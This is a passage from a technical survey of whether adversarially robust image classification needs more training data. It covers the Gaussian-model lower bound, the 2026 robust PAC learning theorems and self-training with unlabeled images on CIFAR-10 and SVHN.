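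No one knows which values of $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ to use, either. In the Gaussian model, $\varepsilon$ is relative to the typical entry of $\theta$, which is about 1. Converting 8/255 of the brightness range into those units requires knowing how far apart the classes lie in each pixel, but that distance is hardly meaningful for photographs of cats, which vary in colour and can face either way. The right number of coordinates is also unclear, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so 3,072 pixel values carry much less than 3,072 independent pieces of information.

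Enlarging images from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels would double $\sqrt{d}$, from about 55 to about 111. By the theorem's rate of growth, the number of examples needed for robustness would then roughly double relative to the number needed for clean accuracy, if the clean task stayed equally easy, the attack limit stayed the same and the new pixels brought their own independent noise. Real images fail at least the last condition.

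### How later authors restated the claim

The title of the 2018 paper states the claim without a "may", and later versions often do the same. Even before the paper was published, Lala, Sheng and Bepler (2018) wrote in *Adversarially Robust Generalization*, their notes on a lecture by Mądry, that the bound could explain why robustness on datasets such as CIFAR-10 takes significantly more samples. They hedged the explanation but treated the need for more samples as a fact. They also gave the requirement as $n \ge \sqrt{d}$, omitting the constant and the logarithm.

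Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) stated the claim more strongly in the abstract of *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* than in its review of earlier work. In the abstract, they presented it as a finding that robust training "requires substantially larger datasets", but in the review they wrote only that robustness may require more data. Carmon and colleagues were more careful and tied the gap in data requirements to the "simple Gaussian model" in which Schmidt and colleagues had proved it.

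Xiong and colleagues explained the difference between the datasets by describing CIFAR-10 and SVHN as closer to a Gaussian mixture, and MNIST as closer to a Bernoulli one. In the original paper, Schmidt and colleagues compared MNIST to the Bernoulli model but did not claim that photographs resemble the Gaussian one. The added claim matters because the lower bound would have some bearing on CIFAR-10 if photographs did resemble the Gaussian model.

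A reviewer who recommended the 2018 paper by Schmidt and colleagues changed its claim the most. The reviewer wrote that the analysis shows adversarial examples are a general problem that more training examples can tackle. This turns a claim that more data is necessary into a claim that more data is enough. The paper proved the second claim only for its artificial distributions.

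## Is the extra data requirement a general law of robust learning?

The extra data requirement is not a general law. Schmidt and colleagues proved it in 2018 for a family of distributions on which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy, and their theorem still stands. In August and September 2026, two papers proved that a learner that must handle every possible distribution needs at most a constant factor more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. These results are compatible with the 2018 theorem because they are about the hardest possible distribution.

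### Learning in the worst case

The usual theory of worst-case learning is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". It starts from a hypothesis class, a fixed set of classifiers such as all linear classifiers or all settings of the weights in one network. The learner gets $n$ independent labelled examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least $1-\beta$, it must output a classifier whose error is at most $\alpha$ above that of the best classifier in the class. The sample complexity of the class is the smallest number of examples that is enough to do this for every distribution.

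For problems with two labels, the VC dimension $d$ of the class determines this number up to a constant factor. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Consider the classifiers that answer "positive" to the right of some cutoff on a line. They can give a single point either label, but they can't call the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so $d = 1$. Linear classifiers through the origin in $D$ dimensions have $d = D$. (In this section $D$ is the number of coordinates, because $d$ now means the VC dimension.) If some classifier in the class makes no errors, which theorists call the realizable case, learning takes a number of examples of order

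$$\frac{d + \log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}$$

In the agnostic case, where even the best classifier in the class may make errors, the denominator is $\alpha^2$.

Robust PAC learning keeps this setup but counts robust errors. The attacker may replace an input $x$ with any member of a set $U(x)$. The learner knows these sets, which can be anything, not just small boxes around images. Adversarial training approximates robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples under attack.

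It isn't obvious that robustness should take more data. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives an extreme case in which it takes less. Suppose the attacker can turn any input into any other and the class contains every classifier. Ordinary learning is impossible because the VC dimension is infinite. Under attack, though, the only classifiers worth considering are the two that give every input the same label, and if one of them is always right, a single example identifies it.

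### A class that defeats adversarial training

A proper learner has to return a member of the hypothesis class. An improper learner may return a classifier outside the class, such as a majority vote of several members. In ordinary PAC learning the distinction hardly matters, because picking any classifier in the class that fits the training data is close to optimal. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner, including RERM, can robustly learn, however much data it has.

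Roughly, their construction uses 300 inputs, each with its own neighbourhood of allowed changes, and these neighbourhoods don't overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all 300 inputs positive, but in 100 of the neighbourhoods it labels one point negative. No two classifiers label the same point negative, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

The correct label is always "positive". One classifier is the target, and the data come only from the 200 neighbourhoods where it has no blind spot, so the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. A proper learner given 100 examples sees at most 100 of these safe neighbourhoods and can't tell which of the others are safe. The classifier it returns has 100 blind spots of its own. At best, they all lie in the 200 neighbourhoods the learner hasn't seen, but half of those can also come up in testing. On average, then, at least 50 of the 200 test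 neighbourhoods contain a blind spot, so the robust error is at least 25%. The clean error is zero, even without any training data.

By the same argument, any proper learner with $m$ examples can be made to fail using $3m$ inputs instead of 300. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every $m$ into a single class that no proper learner can robustly learn.

An improper learner can avoid this problem by outputting the majority vote of any three classifiers in the class. At most one of the three is wrong at any given point, so the vote is always "positive" and always right. The example is contrived, but it shows that a large robust generalization gap can have a cause other than a shortage of examples, in this case the requirement to output a single member of the class.

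Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension $d$. Their method trains robust classifiers on many small subsets of the data and combines them by boosting, which gives more weight at each round to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. The number of examples in their guarantee grows, up to logarithmic factors, as $d \cdot d^*$. Here $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class for which suitable inputs produce every possible pattern of answers. It can be as large as $2^{d+1} - 1$. For $d = 10$ that is 2,047, so the method could require about two thousand times as much data as ordinary learning under this guarantee. This was the best general bound known at the time, though nobody had shown that the extra data was necessary.

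Robust learning becomes easier when the goal is relaxed. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) compares a learner attacked within radius $r$ with the best classifier in the class under attacks of radius $(1+\gamma)r$. The learner runs RERM at the larger radius, then answers each query with the majority label in a small region around it, which smooths out isolated errors. The number of examples it needs grows linearly with the VC dimension, but also with the number of coordinates and with $\log(1/\gamma)$. Even with this tolerance, some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be learned by any proper learner.

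### The 2026 theorems

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the exponential factor without any such tolerance. The algorithm is a robust version of bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s. It draws random samples with replacement from the training set, runs RERM on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. In the realizable case, its robust error after $n$ examples is at most a constant times $(d + \log(1/\beta))/n$, which is the ordinary PAC rate. The bound for the agnostic case has extra logarithmic factors.

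A few weeks later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published an independent proof that also removes the logarithms in the agnostic case. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust error of any classifier in the class, their learner's robust error is, with probability at least $1-\beta$, at most

$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\beta))}{n}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\beta)}{n}\right)$$

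for some constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the class, the distribution or the attack. No better rate is possible for all attacks at once, because the bound also has to cover an attacker who can change nothing, and robust learning is then ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost".

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Robust learning could still require more data by a constant factor, and a factor of ten would raise the requirement from 50,000 images to 500,000. The theorem also compares the learner's error with $R^*$, the lowest robust error in the class. If the best classifier has 40% robust error, the theorem guarantees only that the learner's error approaches 40%.

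### Why a vote needs so few examples

In their proof for the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri run RERM on every subset of $n$ training examples. Since some classifier in the class withstands every attack on all $n$ examples, RERM returns a classifier for each subset that withstands every attack on the examples in that subset. The classifiers from all $2^n$ subsets then vote.

To see how the vote does on new inputs, we delete one example and repeat the whole procedure on the rest. The deleted example is hard if an attacker can change its input so that the new vote gets it wrong. If $q$ is the number of hard examples, the claim is that $q \le 60d$, however large $n$ is.

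1. For each hard example, fix one attacked version on which the vote fails. This is its witness.
2. Half of all subsets leave out a given hard example, and the classifiers from these subsets are the ones that vote on it. The vote is wrong at the witness, so at least half of them are wrong there. They come from at least a quarter of all $2^n$ subsets.
3. An average classifier is therefore wrong at no fewer than $q/4$ of the witnesses. Since none can be wrong at more than $q$, at least one subset in sixteen must yield a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ witnesses or more.
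4. The witnesses are $q$ fixed points. If $q$ is larger than $d$, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label them in at most $(eq/d)^d$ different ways, where $e \approx 2.718$. So at least $2^n / \big(16\,(eq/d)^d\big)$ subsets must share one and the same pattern of errors, with at least $q/5$ errors in it.
5. No classifier is wrong at the witness of an example in its own subset, because RERM made it robust there. All the subsets that share this pattern must therefore leave out the same $q/5$ or more examples. At most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do.
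6. Steps 4 and 5 are consistent only if
$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d$$
The left side grows exponentially with $q$ and the right side only as a power of it. For $d = 1$ and $q = 60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, so the inequality has already failed. In general it fails from $q = 60d$ onwards.

The deleted example can serve as a new test example, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on $n-1$ examples is at most $60d/n$. With $d = 10$ and $n = 60{,}000$, the bound is 1%.

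Step 4 removes the attacker's freedom. An attacker facing a single classifier can look for points that it in particular gets wrong, and the class in the 2019 counterexample has an unlimited supply of them. To defeat a vote, the attacker needs one point at which half of the classifiers fail together. Once the proof has fixed those points, all that matters is how many ways the class can label them, which ordinary VC theory limits.

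The argument so far bounds only the average error over training sets. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri average the votes of predictors trained on many initial segments of the training data. In the agnostic case, a simple majority discards too much information, so the learner keeps the share of votes for each answer and uses held-out data to choose the cutoff.

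### The cost can come back as computation

A vote over $2^n$ subsets is impractical. Both papers show that a random selection is enough, but the number of classifiers needed grows with $d^*$, which can be exponential in $d$. Montasser notes that for ordinary learning, earlier work had shown that a majority vote of three trained classifiers is optimal.

Montasser proved that the dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable for learners that access the class only through calls to RERM. For every $d$, there are classes with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner that makes fewer than $d^*$ calls can fail, with a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time. More data doesn't help, so for $d = 10$, a learner can fail even with a billion examples and 2,046 robust classifiers.

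The proof uses a class in which any collection of fewer than $d^*$ returned classifiers has two special inputs. Each classifier in the collection gives both inputs the same label, but every other classifier in the class, including the target, labels one positive and the other negative. The learner can find the two inputs but can't tell from the returned classifiers which one is positive. An attacker who can move positive test examples to the truly positive input, and negative ones to the truly negative input, makes any learner wrong about half the time.

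Like the 2019 counterexample, these classes were constructed only to prove that such cases exist. For linear classifiers $d^*$ equals $d$, and for networks of simple threshold units it is at most a power of $d$. Even so, the guarantee would require on the order of 3,072 robust training runs for linear classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, and impractically many for a large network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote among far fewer adversarially trained networks might still reduce the overfitting that Rice and colleagues found, but they leave this open.

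### Why the Gaussian gap survives

The 2018 theorem is compatible with the 2026 theorems, even though Gaussian data are a special case of "every distribution". A worst-case guarantee only sets an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and learning on a particular distribution may take far fewer. Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the Gaussian gap concerned a separate, distribution-specific question.

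The earlier worked example, with $D = 10{,}000$ coordinates, $\sigma = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, makes the difference plain. To reach 1% error:

| | Worst-case guarantee | Sample mean on the Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | a constant times 1,000,000 | 1 example |
| Robust error | a constant times 1,000,000 | 5 examples |

The worst-case guarantees for standard and robust learning are equal up to a constant, and both are far above what the Gaussian data require, which is one example for standard learning and five for robust. As $D$ grows, the Gaussian requirement for robust learning grows only as $\sqrt{D}$, while the worst-case guarantees grow as $D$.

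This explanation requires that the 2018 lower bound never exceed the ceiling while good robust classifiers exist. The lower bound is $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log D)$ examples, so it grows without limit as the noise $\sigma$ increases. In the example, it passes 10,000 when $\sigma$ is about 3,400, but by then the two clusters overlap almost completely, and even a classifier that uses the true $\theta$ has a robust error of about 49%. The 2026 result guarantees only performance close to that of the best classifier in the class, so the lower bound does not contradict it.

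The explanation also implies that the gap should close as ordinary learning gets harder, and it does in Carmon and colleagues' version of the Gaussian model. Robust learning there needs more examples by a factor of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{D/n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the number ordinary learning needs. This factor falls to 1 when $n_0 = \varepsilon^4 D$, which is still well below the ceiling.

Bagging doesn't get around the Gaussian bound either, since that bound holds for every algorithm, including votes.

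So a large gap is possible only where ordinary learning is much easier than the worst case. Photographs seem to meet this condition. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 have millions of weights and generally a VC dimension at least that large, yet they reach 95% clean accuracy with 50,000 images, far fewer than worst-case theory would require. This makes a gap on photographs possible but doesn't establish one, because ordinary learning is just as easy in the Bernoulli model, where a threshold removes the gap entirely. The 2026 theorems therefore neither support nor refute the 2018 forecast, but they do refute the idea that robust learning inherently needs more data regardless of what the data look like.

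### Bounds that depend on the data or the weights

If the gap depends on the distribution, the useful theorems identify which distributions have one. Dan and colleagues' *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* does this for Gaussian clusters with unequal noise, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* does it for linear classifiers on data with separated classes.

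Another line of work limits the size of the weights and makes no detailed assumption about the distribution. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of some classifier in the class can line up with a random string of +1s and −1s on the training inputs. If random strings are easy to match, a good score on the training set means little. The adversarial version uses each input's loss after the attack. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) report in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that Yin and colleagues proved in 2019 that the adversarial complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one and depends on the input dimension.

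An ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so it adds a term of order $\varepsilon\|w\|_1/\sqrt{n}$ to the complexity. If training limits only the Euclidean length of $w$, say to 1, then $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the dimension, and the number of examples must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 D$ to keep the extra term constant. If training limits $\|w\|_1$ itself, this term no longer depends on the dimension. A learner that can assume that few coordinates matter therefore has a much better guarantee.

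These are upper bounds, though, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove that robust learning needs more data. The method of proof may just be too crude. Rademacher bounds work by showing that training error is close to test error for every classifier in the class at once. In the 2019 counterexample, the two errors are far apart for some classifiers, yet a vote of three classifiers still classifies everything correctly.

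The bounds for deep networks are especially doubtful. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that earlier bounds grow with the network's depth and width and with the spread of the data, and calls this counter-intuitive. Chu's own bound on the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity does not grow with any of these, but it has a slower rate, of order $n^{-1/D}$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $D = 3{,}072$ coordinates, a hundred times as many images would shrink such a term by only about 0.15%, so the bound can't be used to estimate how many images a robust network needs.

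### When more data widens the gap

Chen and colleagues proved that extra data can make a robust classifier fall further behind an ordinary one on clean test inputs. This gap in clean performance differs from both the sample-complexity gap and the robust generalization gap. In their main model, the data again form two Gaussian clusters, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, but the noise may differ between coordinates. The classifier is linear, no weight may exceed $W$ in absolute value, and the loss is minus the score, $-y\,(w\cdot x)$.

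With this loss, training can choose each coordinate's weight separately. Ordinary training sets the weight to $W$ or $-W$, matching the sign of the coordinate's label-weighted average. Robust training does the same only if the average exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because the attacker could more than cancel the coordinate's contribution.

Suppose there is one coordinate, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$. The table gives the expected score on clean inputs, as a fraction of the highest possible score.

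| Examples | Ordinary training | Robust training, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Robust training, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When the attack is weaker than the signal, the robust classifier's gap behind the standard one grows from 0.01 to 0.11 as training data increases, then shrinks to 0.02. When the attack is stronger than the signal, the gap keeps growing, because with more data the robust learner ignores the coordinate more reliably. Chen and colleagues proved that both patterns hold in general in this model. They found the same trends, with some oscillation, in a model with binary inputs, and experiments with a simple linear regression also showed the change from one pattern to the other.

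In the last column, the robust classifier also gets worse on clean inputs in absolute terms. A companion paper, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), examines such effects and distinguishes three outcomes of adding data: generalization may improve, get worse, or go through double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again.

These results don't show that extra data makes a classifier less robust. In the last column, the attacker can overwhelm the signal, so a weight of zero is the right choice, and the learner arrives at it from the examples. The results do cast doubt on the idea that enough data will always bring a robust classifier's clean accuracy up to that of an ordinary one. The outcome depends on whether the features that ordinary classifiers rely on are stronger than the attack. The linear loss also exaggerates the effect, because it rewards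 ever larger scores, while a real classifier only needs to get the sign right.

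## Can unlabeled images supply the missing data?

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples that robustness requires don't need labels. Four groups independently published work on this idea in May and June 2019. Three proved a version of it for the Gaussian model, and two also used it to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hundreds of thousands of new images.

A classifier can get an attacked image wrong for two reasons. It may already be wrong about the unaltered image, or the attack may change its answer. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, turned this into a bound:

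$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{some allowed change alters the answer}] + \text{standard error}$$

Only the second term involves the correct labels, and the first term is usually larger. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87% clean accuracy and 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 13 points of its robust error came from mistakes on clean images and 40 from answers that the attack changed. Training can reduce this instability on any image, labeled or not.

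### Averaging out wrong labels

The simplest way to use unlabeled data is self-training, a technique that dates from the 1960s. A classifier trained on the labeled examples assigns a pseudo-label to every unlabeled input. A second classifier then trains on the pseudo-labels as if they were correct.

We can see why this works in the earlier Gaussian example, with 10,000 coordinates, every entry of $\theta$ equal to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This time we raise the noise $\sigma$ from 6 to 10 so that the first classifier makes more mistakes.

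1. Use one labelled example as the weights. The standard error is 16% and the robust error 84%.
2. Let this classifier label 50 new inputs. It gets about 42 right and 8 wrong.
3. Multiply each input by its pseudo-label and average the results. In every coordinate, an input with the right label contributes a signal of $+1$ and an input with the wrong label $-1$. The average signal is $(42-8)/50 = 0.68$.
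4. Averaging also reduces the noise in each coordinate, from 10 to $10/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.41$.
5. The ratio of signal to noise is now 0.48, which is what 23 correctly labelled examples would give. The robust error is about 1%.

Wrong labels shrink the signal but leave the noise unchanged. If a share $e$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, $m$ of them are worth about $(1-2e)^2 m$ correct ones. With a third of them wrong, the learner needs nine times as many inputs as it would with correct labels. Even with 45% wrong, which is only slightly better than chance, the learner can still succeed with a hundred times as many.

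Carmon and colleagues proved this in general. (Ludwig Schmidt, the first author of the 2018 paper, was one of them.) They set the noise to $\sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}$, which makes $n_0$ labelled examples just enough for a standard error of at most one third. If $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough, self-training with $n_0$ labels and $m$ unlabeled inputs then has an expected robust error of at most 0.1% as soon as

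$$m \;\ge\; 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$$

Self-training needs no more labels than a rough ordinary classifier does, but it needs up to 72 times as many inputs as training on labelled data alone, because the constant in its guarantee is 288 instead of 4. Most of that factor of 72 allows for very poor pseudo-labels.

The first classifier's mistakes depend on the noise in the inputs, so the noise might not cancel. But a linear classifier's output depends on only one direction of the input, so the noise in the other $d-1$ directions is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out as usual.

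The 2018 lower bound still holds when some of the inputs are unlabelled, because an algorithm that receives labels can always ignore some of them. The bound therefore applies to the total number of inputs. Self-training lets the learner replace some labelled inputs with unlabelled ones, but it doesn't reduce the total it needs.

Uesato and colleagues proved that a single label, again with on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ unlabeled inputs, is enough when the noise is much lower, with $\sigma$ at most $\frac{1}{32}d^{1/4}$. Zhai and colleagues also used one label, but they estimated $\theta$ by finding the direction in which the unlabeled inputs vary most, which is the line through the two class centres. They used the label only to decide which end is positive. Their guarantee requires on the order of $d$ unlabeled inputs, many more than $\sqrt{d}$.

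Unlabeled data are less useful when some of them are irrelevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues modelled irrelevant inputs as noise with no class signal, so each one acts like an input with a random pseudo-label. If only half of the inputs are relevant, the signal halves and the learner needs four times as many inputs in total, or twice as many relevant ones. If a tenth are relevant, it needs a hundred times as many in total. Carmon and colleagues also proved that self-training can't reduce this requirement by more than a constant factor.

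### How few labels are enough in the worst case

The saving in labels extends beyond Gaussian data to the worst-case setting, which Attias, Hanneke and Mansour studied in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (2022). They found that the number of labels depends on the largest number of inputs whose entire neighbourhoods the class can label in every possible way, rather than on the VC dimension. This measure is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller. In the earlier extreme case, where an attacker can turn any input into any other, the VC dimension is infinite but the new measure is 1.

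When some classifier in the class has no robust error, the number of labels needed is proportional to this measure, up to logarithmic factors. The learner also needs about as many unlabeled inputs as a fully supervised method needs labeled ones. In a procedure that resembles self-training, it learns an accurate classifier from the few labels, uses it to label the remaining inputs, and passes everything to a supervised robust learner. Attias and colleagues point out that ordinary PAC learning has no comparable saving.

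The result is much weaker when every classifier in the class makes some robust errors. If the lowest robust error in the class is $\eta$, the small number of labels guarantees only that the learner's robust error is at most about $3\eta$. No learner with so few labels can guarantee much less than $1.5\eta$, and getting close to $\eta$ itself can take far more labels. A guarantee of $3\eta$ is meaningless once $\eta$ reaches one third, and the best CIFAR-10 networks in 2019 had robust errors above one third. The theory therefore can't explain why a few thousand labels worked so well on photographs.

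### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues adapted self-training to neural networks by using a different kind of training in each stage:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 96.0% clean accuracy.
2. Use this network to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabeled image.
3. Train a new network for robustness on both sets. On CIFAR-10, each batch contained equal numbers of original and added images, so an original image counted ten times as much as an added one.

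The first network doesn't have to be robust, because it only sees unaltered images. For the last step, Carmon and colleagues used the loss of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues had published earlier in 2019:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, $D$ measures how much two such lists differ, and $\beta$, which they set to 6, balances the two terms. The first term rewards accuracy on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the network's output under attack and doesn't use the label.

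The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of about 79 million 32-by-32 pictures gathered through keyword searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Most of the other pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a second network to pick out the ones that do. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 training set and a million tiny images with unrelated keywords, which formed an eleventh class. They removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images and kept the 50,000 pictures per class that the network classified most confidently. They estimated that 90–95% of the resulting 500,000 images were relevant, though many of those labelled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

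They needed no such filter for SVHN, which has a core training set of about 73,000 digits and another 531,000 easier ones. They removed the labels from the easier digits, which also let them measure what the missing labels would have added.

| Training data | Attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labelled (published TRADES network) | 8/255 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
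| The same plus 500,000 unlabeled | 8/255 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled | 4/255 | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same plus 531,000 unlabeled | 4/255 | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same plus 531,000 labelled | 4/255 | 97.5% | 86.4% |

On SVHN, pseudo-labels produced 96% of the gain that true labels did. This was a favourable case, since only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

The seven-point gain on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the added images. Network size can't explain it, because the TRADES network was slightly larger than Carmon and colleagues' network. When they trained their own network with the TRADES settings on only the original 50,000 images, and stopped when robust accuracy was highest, it reached 54.1%. Without early stopping, robust accuracy fell towards the end of training, as Rice and colleagues would also find, but it didn't fall when the added images were included.

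The gain also persists under stronger attacks. The self-trained network later scored 59.5% under AutoAttack, three points below the original figure. The TRADES network lost about as much, falling to 52.6%, under a stronger attack devised by Uesato and colleagues. Carmon and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a certain size. At a limit of 2/255, the added images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

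### Did ordinary training gain as much?

The 2018 argument implies that new images should keep improving robust accuracy after clean accuracy has levelled off, and on CIFAR-10 they did. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 images for ordinary self-training, clean accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 96.4%, and robust accuracy was zero. But this comparison is a little unfair to ordinary training, because a network trained on another network's labels also learns that network's mistakes.

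SVHN allows a fairer comparison, because the true labels are available. With ordinary training, they raised clean accuracy from 96.6% to 98.2%. That is only 1.6 points, against 11.1 points for robust accuracy with robust training. But the proportion of errors removed was nearly the same:

| Change from adding 531,000 images | Errors removed, ordinary training (clean images) | Errors removed, robust training (under attack) |
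|---|---|---|
| With true labels | 47% | 45% |
| With pseudo-labels | 15% | 43% |

Counted in errors instead of points, labelled data helped ordinary training as much as robust training, but only robust training got almost the whole benefit without labels. This fits the 2019 theory very well. The equal benefit from labelled data makes it weaker support for the 2018 claim that robustness has a special need for data.

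### Less loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, and robust self-training reduced this drop. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on unaltered images by almost five points, to 89.7%, while also raising robust accuracy. That was still well below the 96.0% that ordinary training reached on unaltered images.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) offers an explanation based on a toy regression problem in which the robust solution is a staircase-shaped function. With few training points, robust training generalizes worse to clean inputs than ordinary training does, but the gap shrinks with more points. Ordinary training needs only a few labels to learn its solution, which can then label as many more points as robust training needs. Self-training on these points removes most of the gap.

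*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training eliminates the trade-off in linear regression. The pseudo-labels come from the ordinary solution, so they pull the robust solution towards it on typical inputs. The proof assumes that the attacker's changes never alter the correct answer. In the model of Chen and colleagues, where more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models, the attacker can overwhelm the signal, and no amount of unlabeled data would help with that.

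### What the parallel papers found

Uesato and colleagues tested whether labels matter. They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated 32,000 others as unlabeled. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with the 4,000 images alone, 54.1% with the unlabeled images added, and 55.5% when the added images had their true labels. All three accuracies were measured with the same fairly weak attack.

They also deliberately corrupted the pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy hardly changed until about a fifth of them were wrong, and it fell by less than ten points when half were. In ordinary training, accuracy dropped by nearly one point for every extra percentage point of pseudo-labels that the first network got wrong. This difference would be expected if the added images mainly teach the network to keep its answer stable.

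When they added Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, the gains were smaller. The table shows robust accuracy under their strongest attack.

| Added images | Network depth | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (published TRADES network) | 34 layers | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 34 layers | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 layers | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 layers | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 106 layers | 56.3% |

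At equal depth, the best result with extra images beat TRADES by less than a point, so most of the progress came from the deeper network. Uesato and colleagues noticed that robust accuracy with these larger training sets was low even on the training images, which suggests that the smaller network couldn't fit them.

They blamed the drop at 500,000 on irrelevant images. They had selected pictures by keyword and by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which had to assign every image to one of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues trained their filter to also recognize images that belonged to none of the classes, and they gained seven points from the same number of images from the same collection. The filter probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the two groups also used different losses and training settings.

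Zhai and colleagues removed the labels from part of CIFAR-10, without adding new images, and at every training step treated the network's current prediction on an unlabeled image as correct. With 10,000 labeled images, using the other 40,000 without labels raised robust accuracy from 37.5% to 42.5%, compared with 50.0% when all the images had labels. That is 40% of the gain from having all the labels, whereas Uesato and colleagues got over 90% in a similar test. Fixed pseudo-labels from an accurate ordinary network seem to work better than the changing predictions of a partly trained robust one. Carmon and colleagues reached the same conclusion using their 500,000 images, where a method that trained the network only to keep its predictions stable gave 56.5% instead of 62.5%.

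The fourth paper, *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019), uses a different threat model, in which the attacker can shift the whole distribution of the data by a limited amount. Its method gives each unlabeled image a probability for every class instead of a single pseudo-label, so that early mistakes do less harm. Its guarantee holds only if the share of labeled data exceeds a minimum, which is high when the inputs reveal little about their classes. A more pessimistic choice of labels lowers this minimum but weakens the guarantee. Like Zhai and colleagues, Najafi and colleagues experimented only with removing labels, so neither paper tests whether more images help.

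### Pretraining on other labelled images

A few months before these papers, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) had tried a different source of data in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and labeled with 1,000 classes, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data. Pretraining raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 57.4% and barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 87.3% to 87.1%.

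Pretraining hardly depended on images related to CIFAR-10. In a check with smaller networks, removing the 153 related ImageNet classes lowered the score by only about one point. Carmon and colleagues, who used self-training, got almost no gain when they replaced all 500,000 of their images with random ones. The results probably differ because pretraining uses the images' own labels, while self-training has to assign even a picture of a teapot to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

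But the size of the pretraining gain is doubtful. When Hendrycks and colleagues restarted their attack 1,000 times on a tenth of the test set, robust accuracy fell to 52.9%. The 45.8% baseline also came from a network trained for too long. Rice and colleagues later reached 56.8% with early stopping alone, so part of the benefit may have come from the short second stage of training rather than the ImageNet images.

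### How far the supply went

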